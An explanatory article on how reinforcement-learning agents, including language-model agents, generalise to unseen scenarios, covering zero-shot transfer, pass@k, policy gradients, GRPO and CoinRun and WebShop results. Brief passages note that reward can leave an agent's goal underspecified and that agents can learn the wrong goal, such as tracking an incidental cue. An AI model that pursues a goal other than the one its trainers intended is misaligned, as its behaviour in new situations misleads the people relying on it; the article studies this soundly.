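# Generalisation to unseen scenarios in reinforcement learning, and getting behaviour right on the first attempt

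## What counts as an unseen scenario and as a first attempt?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers have used this method to build game-playing systems, robot controllers and, more recently, language models that browse websites and write software. All of these systems eventually encounter situations that were not in their training, so training had no earlier attempts at them to reinforce. Research on generalisation in reinforcement learning studies how well the systems perform in such situations and which features of their training affect that performance.

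As late as 2021, much reinforcement learning research still tested each program in exactly the environment where it had trained, as Kirk, Zhang and colleagues observed in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Most of the definitions below come from their survey.

### Agents, policies and returns

The program that acts is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. For example, a customer might ask a language model that shops online to find and order a waterproof jacket, size M, for under €80. At each step, the agent receives an observation (the text of the current web page) and produces an action, such as a search or a click. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated shop called WebShop, where these are the only two actions, as one of its five test environments. The agent's *policy*, written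 $\pi$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's adjustable numbers, called its weights.

A *reward* is the number that comes back after an action. For the shopping agent, let it be 1 for buying an item that fits the request and 0 for everything else. One run from start to finish, here from the customer's request to a purchase or a surrender, is an *episode*. The *return* is the total reward in an episode of $T$ steps:

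$$R(\tau) = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

The trajectory $\tau$ is the full record of states, actions and rewards. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) describes language-model agents in the same terms, with each action a string of tokens, the word fragments a model outputs. Both the policy and the environment involve chance, so the same agent may earn 1 on one attempt and 0 on the next, even when the request is the same. The goal is therefore a policy that maximises the *expected* sum of rewards (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). When the only reward is a 1 or 0 at the end, the expected return is the probability of success.

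### Scenarios as contexts

The usual mathematical description of an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. One such process can describe one shop. To describe fifty of them together, researchers add a *context* $c$, which fixes everything that can differ between episodes. Kirk and colleagues write the resulting *contextual Markov decision process* as

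$$\mathcal{M} = (S', A, O, R, T, C, \phi, p(s'|c), p(c))$$

Here $C$ is the set of all contexts and $p(c)$ is the probability of context $c$. $S'$ holds the part of the state that changes during an episode, such as the open page and the contents of the basket, and $p(s'|c)$ is the distribution of its starting value in context $c$. $A$, $R$ and $T$ are the actions, the reward function and the transition function. $O$ is the set of observations, and $\phi$ is the function that maps state and context to what the agent observes. The context can change only between episodes. It determines everything about the environment except the set of actions, which is the same in every context.

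"Scenario" is a plainer word for a context. For the shopping agent, a scenario consists of the shop's layout, stock, prices and returns policy, together with the customer's request. A new request in a familiar shop is therefore a mildly unseen scenario, and every scenario in a fifty-first shop is unseen. The agent may not observe the whole context. For example, it can see the layout but might miss a no-refunds rule on a terms page it never opens.

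Next one chooses a training set $C_{\text{train}}$ and a test set $C_{\text{test}}$: the scenarios of the fifty shops, say, and those of the fifty-first. Kirk and colleagues define *zero-shot policy transfer* as the problem of producing a policy, from a fixed amount of interaction with the training scenarios alone, that maximises the expected return over the test scenarios:

$$J(\pi, C_{\text{test}}) = \mathbb{E}_{c \in C_{\text{test}}}\big[J(\pi, c)\big]$$

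where $J(\pi, c)$ is the expected return in the single scenario $c$, and the average weights each scenario by $p(c)$, rescaled to sum to one over the test set. "Zero-shot" rules out any training in the test scenarios and any data from them beforehand. A standard instance is Procgen, OpenAI's suite of arcade-style games whose levels a program generates from a seed number. The agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 fixed levels, and the test then draws from the full range of levels.

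The *generalisation gap* is $J(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$. An agent that succeeds on 90% of requests in the fifty shops and 60% in the fifty-first has a gap of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. A small gap doesn't prove that a policy is good, since a policy that clicks at random fails everywhere and has a gap of about zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gap alongside test performance, never instead of it.

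The definition doesn't guarantee that transfer is possible. Transfer depends on what the new scenario has in common with the old ones, and one can easily construct a contextual process in which no amount of training helps with the new contexts. For example, if the button marked "Cancel" placed the order in the fifty-first shop, an agent that had learned to use it correctly in the first fifty would buy something by mistake.

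### How new is new?

An unseen scenario is least novel when it is drawn from the same range as the training scenarios. For example, someone might pick fifty-one shops at random from one directory, train the agent on fifty and hold one back. The last shop is unseen but not *out of distribution*, a term for scenarios from a different range or mix than the training scenarios.

High scores on unseen tasks may reflect little more than thorough coverage of the training scenarios. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, call a state *reachable* if some sequence of actions in the training scenarios has a non-zero chance of leading to it. Their agent trained from 40 starting states in a small grid of four rooms. One test set changed only the agent's position and direction, so the agent could have reached those states during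 training. The other also moved the doorways to an arrangement absent from training, which made its states unreachable. In the shopping example, a task that opens on the basket page of shop twelve is reachable, but a task in the fifty-first shop is not. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), in *Explore-Go*, concede that a policy that completely overfitted to the reachable states would appear to generalise perfectly on reachable tests, and they doubt that "generalisation" is the right word there. They also point out that unreachable test states can still come from the training distribution.

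New combinations of familiar values are a step further from the training scenarios. Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated world in which friction and gravity vary. In training, friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity ranges from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in a pair that never occurred in training, and the agent has had no chance to learn that the two can vary together. The fifty-first shop would be a case like this if it priced in yen and used a size chart, when every yen shop in training sold items in one size and every shop with a size chart priced in euros.

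A scenario can also be unseen because it includes values outside the training range, such as friction of 1.1 with gravity of 1.5, or an order for forty items when training orders stopped at five. Some factors, such as payment method, have no natural order, so any value absent from training counts as outside the range. Kirk and colleagues rank these cases by likely difficulty, from easiest to hardest: values between known values of an ordered factor, unseen combinations that involve unordered factors, values beyond the range of an ordered factor, and entirely new values of an unordered factor. Each additional factor outside its training range makes the test harder.

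They saw no reason to expect a standard reinforcement-learning policy to cope with entirely unseen values, and thought it would need something extra, such as prior knowledge or adaptation on the spot. That judgement fits agents trained from scratch. But a language-model agent starts from a *base model*, the pre-trained model to which reinforcement learning is then applied, and its pre-training text very probably described payment methods that none of the fifty shops accepted. For such an agent, "unseen" therefore means only unseen during reinforcement learning.

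The largest step changes what the agent observes and which actions work. Suppose the fifty-first shop has no web pages and takes orders through a programming interface that returns raw data and expects typed commands. Strictly speaking, the contextual process excludes this case because its set of actions is fixed. A network with one output for "search" and one for "click" has no way to send the commands. A language model can at least attempt the task, because its actions are strings of text. The set of possible strings is the same for every shop, but different strings work in different shops. Xi and colleagues test this kind of transfer separately from new tasks inside a known environment. Their environments include WebShop, which has two actions, and ALFWorld, a simulated household with thirteen commands, including "heat", "slice" and "examine". ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" after every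 invalid command, which gives an agent with the wrong habits little help in correcting them.

### Three meanings of "first attempt"

A first attempt is the first episode in a scenario, with no prior practice or weight updates in it. The term still covers situations with considerably different requirements.

In the simplest case, the agent's weights are frozen, so whatever it gets right comes from what it learned in training or pre-training. For example, an agent trained on fifty online shops opens a fifty-first, types the sort of query that worked in the others, clicks on the best match and pays.

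An agent with frozen weights can also learn from what it sees within the episode. Say the shop's search box accepts only product codes, and the first query finds nothing. If the policy takes the whole history of the episode as its input, that input now includes the failed search, so the next query can be different. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews agents of this kind, whose performance improves as the record of their observations and actions grows. (The "context" in that title is this record, not the scenario $c$.) Kirk and colleagues allow such adaptation under zero-shot policy transfer as long as it happens within a single episode.

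That proviso matters because the record often spans several episodes in the work that Moeini and colleagues survey. An agent that fails on Monday and has Monday's transcript in its input on Tuesday is making a second attempt, even if its weights are frozen. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) distinguishes adaptation in the context, in a retained external artifact and in the network's parameters. The artifact is easy to overlook, but if the agent has a file of notes on the fifty-first shop from an earlier run, its next run there is no more a first attempt than if that earlier run had updated its weights.

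In the remaining sense, a first attempt is a decision that cannot be repeated because failure is irreversible. In the fifty-first shop, the agent can undo every step with the back button until it confirms an order for a jacket marked "final sale, no refunds". If the size is wrong, the money cannot be recovered. Irreversibility is a property of the scenario, not the agent, so it can occur with either way of acting described above. An agent that learns within the episode may read the returns page and check the size chart before it confirms, but nothing it learns afterwards can change this purchase.

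Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *You Only Live Once*, study a similar setting in which an agent gets one long trial in a changed environment and must complete the task once, without resets or human help. Their motivating example is a rescue robot that has to retrieve an object from a collapsed building it knew before the disaster. The trial is the agent's first episode in the changed environment, but the agent keeps updating its weights throughout, sometimes over tens of thousands of steps. They also assume that the environment has no dead ends, so the agent can recover from any mistake. A non-refundable purchase is a dead end, although one wrong jacket is a tolerable loss. Failures that must not happen even once pose a harder problem for training.

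### Counting successes: pass@1, pass@k and regret

*pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Estimating it takes many attempts, none of which can be affected by earlier ones. For example, a tester can run the agent ten times on the same request in a simulated copy of the fifty-first shop, resetting the copy and erasing the agent's record between runs. If three runs succeed, the estimate of pass@1 is 3/10 = 0.30. Xi and colleagues average the scores from eight attempts per task, which estimates the same quantity on their pass-or-fail tasks.

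*pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with known probability $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$, so $p = 0.30$ and $k = 5$ give 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83. In practice $p$ is itself an estimate, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, warn that putting an estimate into that formula gives a biased answer. They run $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random selection of $k$ contains at least one success:

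$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With ten runs, three successes and $k = 5$, the estimate is 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92. An estimate from one batch of ten can be too high or too low, but the average over many batches approaches the true value. The simpler formula gives estimates that are too low on average.

The two measures can differ widely. On 164 hand-written programming problems, Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, solved 28.8% with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. The larger figure assumes that something can pick out the right answer afterwards. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the best of $k$ samples, chosen by an oracle that already has the tests. A version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% with a hundred when the tests were used to pick the answer. When the answer was picked from the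 hundred by the model's average confidence, the figure was 44.5%. Programmers often do have tests to run, but a shopping agent buying a final-sale jacket has no such test. Only pass@1 matters for that purchase, because a pass@5 of 0.83 would mean paying for as many as five jackets to get one that fits.

*Regret* compares a policy with the best that any policy could achieve in the same scenario. If a perfect shopper could satisfy only 65% of requests in the fifty-first shop, because the rest are out of stock, and the agent satisfies 60%, its regret is 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05. The same agent had a generalisation gap of 0.30, and on these figures most of that gap comes from the shop's missing stock. Unlike the gap, regret can therefore distinguish a poor policy from a hard scenario. It can also be used to choose among policies cautiously. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised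 Environment Design* (2020) uses *minimax regret*, which means preferring the policy whose worst regret across all environments is smallest. However, as *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) acknowledges, calculating regret requires the optimal policy for every scenario, which is generally unavailable. For the fifty-first shop, someone would first have to work out how many of the customers' requests its stock could satisfy.

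## How can reward shape behaviour in situations where it was never given?

The shopping agent uses the same weights in every shop, so rewards that changed those weights in the first fifty shops also affect its behaviour in the fifty-first. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the policy computes its action probabilities from them and from what it observes. Reward does not enter this calculation unless the designers include past rewards among the observations. Without that input, the policy would keep buying with the same probabilities even if the fifty-first shop gave a reward of −100 for every purchase.

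### The policy gradient

Language-model agents usually learn by a *policy gradient* method. The agent runs an episode, sampling each action from its current probabilities, and the environment scores the result. For each action, the training procedure works out which small change in the weights would make that action more likely in that state, then changes the weights in that direction by an amount proportional to the score. The next episode uses the new weights.

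If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $J(\theta)$ for the expected return in training, the formula is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big]$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ means the gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. Each update multiplies this gradient by a small number, called the learning rate, and adds the result to the weights.

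The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the formula from the probability $p_\theta(\tau)$ of a whole trajectory. The identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ turns the gradient of the expected return into the average of $R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$, which sampled episodes can estimate. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the starting state's probability, the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each next state. Its logarithm is therefore a sum. Only the policy's terms contain $\theta$, so the environment's terms drop out of the gradient and training needs no model of how a shop works. Each remaining term belongs to a state the agent visited and an action it took there, so training in fifty shops contributes no term for the fifty-first.

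Returns vary greatly by chance, so implementations usually subtract a *baseline*, such as the average return over recent episodes, from each return. The difference is called the *advantage*. Training then makes actions from better-than-average episodes more likely and actions from worse-than-average episodes less likely. Subtracting the baseline can make the gradient estimate less noisy, and it leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the action.

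*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes its baseline from a group of $G$ attempts at the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{S}$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of attempt $i$ and $R_i$ is its return, while $\bar{R}$ and $S$ are the average and the standard deviation of all $G$ returns in the group.

Suppose the shopping agent makes eight attempts at one request and two succeed. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. When the only score comes at the end, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so pointless clicks in a successful attempt become more likely along with the useful ones. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

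The full GRPO objective limits how far the policy moves. Token $t$ of attempt $i$ contributes

$$\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}]$$

and training maximises the average of this quantity, taken first over the tokens of each attempt and then over the attempts in the group. Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the attempt. The clip stops the update from pushing a token's probability any further once it has moved by a fraction $\varepsilon$ in the favoured direction. The last term penalises distance from a frozen reference model. It measures that distance by the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they separate. The penalty applies to outputs for training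 questions, so it does not directly constrain the policy anywhere else.

*DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to about 144,000 questions related to two English collections of mathematics problems, with 64 attempts per question. The reinforcement-learning phase used no data from two Chinese benchmarks, but scores on them also rose, from 73.2% to 79.6% and from 84.6% to 88.8%. These gains must have come through weights that the model uses for both the English and the Chinese problems.

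### A policy with two cues

A robot at a junction can turn left or right. Its input $x_1$ is 1 if an arrow points right, and its input $x_2$ is 1 if a lamp is lit. It turns right with probability $\sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a probability. Both weights start at 0, so the robot turns right half the time in every state. In training, the robot only sees state (1,1), where the arrow points right and the lamp is lit. Turning right earns a reward of 1, and turning left earns 0.

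When the robot first turns right, the gradient of the log-probability is $(1-0.5)\times(1,1)$. With a learning rate of 1, the weights become (0.5, 0.5). The probability of turning right rises to 73% in (1,1) and to 62% in (1,0), where the robot has never been. Both inputs are always 1 in training, so every later update adds the same amount to both weights. If training stops when the weights are (2,2), the robot turns right 98% of the time in (1,1) and 88% of the time in the unseen states (1,0) and (0,1).

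Suppose the arrow is the cue that matters. Turning right is then correct in (1,0) and wrong in (0,1), but training with shared weights has made it more likely in both, by the same amount. The robot's gain in accuracy in (1,0) cancels its loss in (0,1), so it averages 50% over the two unseen states. A lookup table, with a separate entry for each state, would have the same average, because training would change only its entry for (1,1) and leave the other two at 50%.

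Training the robot in (0,1) as well, where turning left earns the reward, can separate the cues. Since $x_1$ is 0 there, each rewarded left turn lowers only the lamp's weight, while rewarded right turns in (1,1) still raise both weights. The arrow's weight rises and the lamp's falls below zero. With weights such as (6, −3), the robot turns right 95% of the time in (1,1), 5% in (0,1) and over 99% in (1,0), which it has still never visited. Adding (1,0) instead, with right turns rewarded, would not have helped, because it would have raised the arrow's weight and left the lamp's at 2 or more. The robot would still turn right at least 88% of the time in (0,1).

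### Many policies with the same training return

With (1,1) as the only training state, any two weights that add up to 4 earn the same return:

| Weights (arrow, lamp) | Turns right in training | Arrow only | Lamp only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 98% | 88% | 88% |
| (4, 0) | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| (0, 4) | 98% | 50% | 98% |
| (10, −6) | 98% | over 99% | under 1% |
| (−6, 10) | 98% | under 1% | over 99% |

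These policies all earn the same reward, so reward gives no basis for choosing among them, and no choice is best without further assumptions. For example, weights of (10, −6) work very well if the arrow matters but very badly if the lamp does. Kirk and colleagues call the aim of improving generalisation without added assumptions "inherently underspecified", since a change that helps in some settings could do harm in others. In more capable agents, reward can also leave open which goal the agent pursues.

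The ambiguity also appears outside toy examples. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained neural-network policies on the same expert data with different random seeds. They used formal verification to find policies that behaved identically in every state they could reach, and showed that these policies could still rely on different input features. When the environment changed, ensembles of these policies were more robust than individual members, so the members must have acted differently in some states. The policies learned by imitation, not from reward, but because they behaved identically in the training environment, they would have received identical returns there, and more testing there would not have revealed the difference. For supervised models, *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) similarly concludes that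 validation within the training domain is not a reliable way to select a model for use outside it.

*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) proved a version of the result for a standard control problem. A controller must steer a state, a list of $D$ numbers, to zero, and the cost at each step is the state's squared distance from zero. If the starting states used in training leave some directions of this $D$-dimensional space uncovered, infinitely many controllers achieve the lowest possible training cost, and they can differ arbitrarily in the uncovered directions.

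When policy gradient training starts from zero weights, the states visited during training determine which controller it learns. Razin and colleagues show that this controller applies no control to a state perpendicular to every state encountered in training. In a system where an uncontrolled state does not move, nothing transfers to the directions that training did not cover. In another system, an uncontrolled state cycles through all $D$ directions, so training from one starting state does transfer. For episodes of $H$ steps, the remaining error is at most $4(D-1)^2/(H+D)^2$ times that of a controller that ignores the uncovered directions. With $D=5$, that bound is 0.64 for 5 steps and 0.0064 for 95.

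A similar pattern appeared with neural-network controllers for a simulated pendulum and quadcopter. An untrained controller lets the quadcopter fall, so the controller also learned from low altitudes early in training. Once trained, it performed almost perfectly when started lower than it ever had been in training. The proofs assume exact gradients and known physics, so they give no guarantees for a language model that shops online.

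### What settles the choice

Architecture determines which situations share weights, as the comparison with the lookup table shows. Input encoding also matters. Suppose a lit lamp registers as 3 instead of 1. The gradient then raises the lamp's weight three times as fast as the arrow's, and when the robot reaches 98% in training, the arrow's weight is 0.4 and the lamp's is 1.2. The robot turns right 60% of the time for a lone arrow and 97% for a lone lamp.

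Changing the optimiser, the rule that converts gradients into weight changes, would alter those figures again. The widely used Adam optimiser divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. This cancels the lamp's threefold advantage, so both weights grow at the same rate and training reaches 98% when both equal 1. The robot then turns right 73% of the time for a lone arrow and 95% for a lone lamp, even though the training data and reward are unchanged.

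Pre-training supplies the starting point. Suppose the robot begins with weights of (2, −2), so that it turns right 88% of the time for a lone arrow and 12% for a lone lamp, but only half the time in (1,1). Reward in (1,1) adds equal amounts to both weights until they reach (4, 0), which gives 98% for the arrow and 50% for the lamp. This policy is better than the one produced by training from zero, but reward has worsened the robot's response to the lone lamp, which was mostly correct before. Xi and colleagues observed both improvement and harm in a language model with 7 billion parameters, which they tested on WebShop, a shopping task that neither of two training runs rewarded. Reinforcement learning on question answering with a search engine raised the model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, while training in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, lowered it to 10.3.

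Reinforcement learning also tends to keep a model close to its starting point. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared GRPO, using a success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty, with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. At similar performance on a new task, the GRPO models kept their earlier abilities nearly intact, while the supervised models lost much of theirs. Shenfeld and colleagues propose that this happens because reinforcement learning samples answers from the model itself, so it mostly reweights answers that the base model already gives with appreciable probability.

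Researchers trained a small network to identify handwritten digits as odd or even, counting any even digit as a correct answer for an even one. Many ways of answering therefore earned full reward. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task alone, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot of what it had learned before. In language models the figure was 71%. Supervised training on the correct answers closest to the starting model preserved even more of the old behaviour than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that staying close to that model is what protects it. An agent's behaviour in situations where reward was never given may therefore depend more on its base model than on the reward.

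The preparation of the base model therefore matters. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* examined mid-training, an extra stage before reinforcement learning that included expert demonstrations. During later reinforcement learning in other domains, performance stayed stable in the domains mid-training had covered but fell significantly in those it had left out.

The order of training also matters. If the robot starts from zero and learns to turn left at a lone lamp, then to turn right in (1,1), training each time until the correct turn has a probability of 98%, its weights end at (4, 0). In the opposite order, they end at (2, −4). The probability that it turns right at a lone arrow, which it has never seen, is 98% after the first order and 88% after the second. Xi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in BabyAI, and it scored 90.2 on held-out tasks when easy tasks came before hard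 ones, against 86.5 for the reverse. The effect was less than a point for a smaller model in BabyAI, and on WebShop the larger model did very slightly better with hard tasks first, so starting with easy tasks does not always help.

### Critics and untried actions

Many training methods add a second learned function, the *critic*, which estimates future return. A state's value $V(s)$ is the expected return from that state onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ there. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the advantage of an action in these terms:

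$$A(s_t,a_t) = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose a critic puts the shopping agent's chance of success at 0.4 before it opens a size chart and 0.7 afterwards. With $\gamma = 1$, opening the chart has an advantage of 0.3, although the click itself earned nothing. The critic is usually a neural network with shared weights, so it also produces estimates for states and actions that were never in its training data. A policy can therefore learn to favour an action because it leads somewhere that resembles a place where reward came before.

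The estimate may be wrong there, for the same reason that the robot's policy was. Suppose a critic estimates the return from turning right as $v_1x_1 + v_2x_2$, with both weights starting at zero, and trains only in (1,1), where the true return is 1. It settles on weights of (0.5, 0.5), so it predicts 0.5 for both a lone arrow and a lone lamp, where the true returns are 1 and 0. If the critic rates every left turn at 0, an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will turn right in both states. An agent that tried this at a lone lamp would get a reward of 0, which would expose the error, but an agent that learns only from a fixed record of old episodes never gets that correction.

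Errors can also spread between states. Some critics, including many in robot training, learn towards a target of $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which uses the critic's own highest estimate for the next state $s'$. Suppose $s'$ has ten actions, all untried and truly worth 0, and the critic independently overrates or underrates each by 0.5 with equal chance. The probability that the highest estimate is 0.5 is then over 99.9%. The critic therefore learns to overrate earlier actions that lead to $s'$ as well.

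GRPO avoids these errors by not using a critic. *DeepSeekMath* justified this partly by the resources needed to run a second model of comparable size, and partly by the difficulty of learning accurate values for every token when only the last one receives a score. When a method uses a critic to train a separate policy, the critic has no role after training, and its mistakes persist only through their effect on the policy's weights. An agent that chooses actions by their estimated value still needs its critic in the fifty-first shop, where overestimating the value of one button can change what it buys.

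## How much performance is lost in unseen scenarios, and why?

The loss depends mainly on how much changes between training and test. Agents trained on 100 levels of a simple video game solved about a third fewer unseen levels than familiar ones, and training on thousands of levels removed nearly all of that gap. Language-model agents improve far less in a different environment than in the one where they trained, and some do worse there than before training.

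### CoinRun and Procgen

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a platform game called CoinRun to measure how badly agents *overfit*, meaning that they do well on their training levels and poorly on others. The character starts at the far left of a level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character. As in Procgen, a program generates the levels, so the researchers could make as many as they needed and draw the training and test levels from the same distribution.

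They trained eight agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels. A ninth agent got a new level in every episode, about two million in all. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so those with fewer levels replayed each one more often. The researchers ran the experiment five times with newly generated training sets, using both a small network and a deeper one. They then froze the weights and measured the percentage of levels that each agent solved:

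| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, unseen | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The deeper network's gap between training and test scores shrank from 33 points with 100 training levels to about 2 with 4,000 and 0.3 with 16,000. The small network still had a gap of 1.7 points with 16,000 levels. Its gap narrowed partly because its training score fell by 10 points between 100 and 16,000 levels, while its test score rose by 21.

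Other games needed more levels. In a maze game from the same study, an agent with 16,000 training mazes solved 99% of them but 87% of unseen ones, and the gap disappeared only at about 128,000 mazes. In a harder version of CoinRun, with several coins per level, agents with 100 training levels earned an average return of 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on unseen ones. The two scores met at around 25,600 levels. The training return fell to 10.4 at 1,600 levels and then rose, reaching 16.0 with unlimited levels. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this rise to an implicit curriculum, in which the range of difficulties in a large set makes the agent more likely to learn skills that carry over between training levels.

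*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse et al., 2019) extended the experiment to the 16 games of Procgen, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents strongly overfitted small training sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. With 500 levels, the gap was still large in most games. In some of the others, it was small only because the agents played badly on both training and test levels.

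### Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

CoinRun and Procgen agents face new levels of a game whose controls and graphics they already know. Xi and colleagues tested larger changes. They used GRPO to train the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen2.5 in five text environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, BabyAI, SearchQA and TextCraft. In SearchQA, the agent answers questions using a search engine, and in TextCraft, it crafts items from Minecraft.

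Within a single environment, the agents coped well with harder tasks. The researchers divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones by how well the untrained 7-billion-parameter model did on them. Training this model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 it reached by training on hard tasks. In ALFWorld, the model scored 89.7 on hard tasks after training on easy ones and 94.6 after training on hard ones. The corresponding scores in BabyAI were 76.1 and 77.9. Training on easy tasks helped less in SearchQA, where it raised the hard-task score from 10.4 to 21.1, compared with 27.0 after training on hard tasks.

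Changing the environment had a much larger effect. The researchers trained the models in one environment at a time and tested them in all five. These are the scores of the 7-billion-parameter model, with bold marking the environment where it trained:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
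| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

Training in WebShop added 57.9 points there but an average of only 4.8 points in the other four environments. Across all five training runs, the larger model gained an average of 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 elsewhere, while the smaller model gained 50.7 and 3.3. Most scores in unfamiliar environments rose, but 5 of the larger model's 20 fell, as did 7 of the smaller model's. The largest drop was 18.3 points, for the larger model on WebShop after training in BabyAI.

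The researchers also trained the larger model in one environment and then another, covering all 20 ordered pairs. The model usually retained what it had learned in the first. For example, training in TextCraft after WebShop left the WebShop score almost unchanged, at 86.3, and brought the TextCraft score to 82.5, slightly higher than training in TextCraft alone. But the TextCraft score fell from 80.9 to 71.6 after further training in SearchQA, and a model trained in ALFWorld and then BabyAI scored 85.6 in ALFWorld and 75.6 in BabyAI, well below the 92.0 and 88.8 from training in each alone.

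Training in a second environment did not reliably improve performance in the remaining three. The model trained in TextCraft scored 38.3 on WebShop, but further training in BabyAI reduced this to 23.0. The order of training also mattered. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a score of 40.6 on TextCraft, compared with 25.0 for the reverse order.

Training on a random mixture of all five environments gave similar results to training on them one after another, although models trained sequentially sometimes lost more of their skill in ALFWorld and SearchQA. Both approaches included every environment, so the results measure how well a model retains skills in several environments but don't test it in an unseen one. Xi and colleagues used only one family of models, from 2024, and one training algorithm, so larger or newer models may transfer better or worse.

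### Memorised levels and incidental cues

An agent can earn a high return in training by memorising what to do on each level. Cobbe and colleagues showed this by training Procgen agents on levels in a fixed order. Every episode began on the first level, and the agent moved to the next only after completing the current one. In most games the agents became competent on the first several levels. But when the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

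Making exact repetition harder reduced the problem in CoinRun. With 500 training levels, Cobbe and colleagues improved test scores by covering random parts of the screen with coloured rectangles, and by using several standard methods for limiting overfitting. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones and adding a bonus for a more random policy each helped more than any of these, probably because random moves push the agent off its usual route, where a memorised sequence of actions no longer works.

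An agent can also learn general rules that rely on the wrong features, like the robot that turned right whenever it saw a lit lamp. In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede and colleagues built a similar case in a cross-shaped grid, where the agent had to reach the centre. Each of the four training tasks had its own starting place and background colour, so the colour alone was enough to predict the correct move along the best route. An agent that trained mainly on those routes failed when the background was a new colour.

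The coin in CoinRun is always at the far right, so its position is an incidental cue. Moving the coin can reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal.

### States that training never reached

A competent agent mostly trains on states it reaches while succeeding, so it may have little practice in recovering from mistakes. Suppose the shopping agent always chose the right jacket size in training. If a test in one of the same shops starts with the wrong size in the basket, the agent has to correct an error it never made during training.

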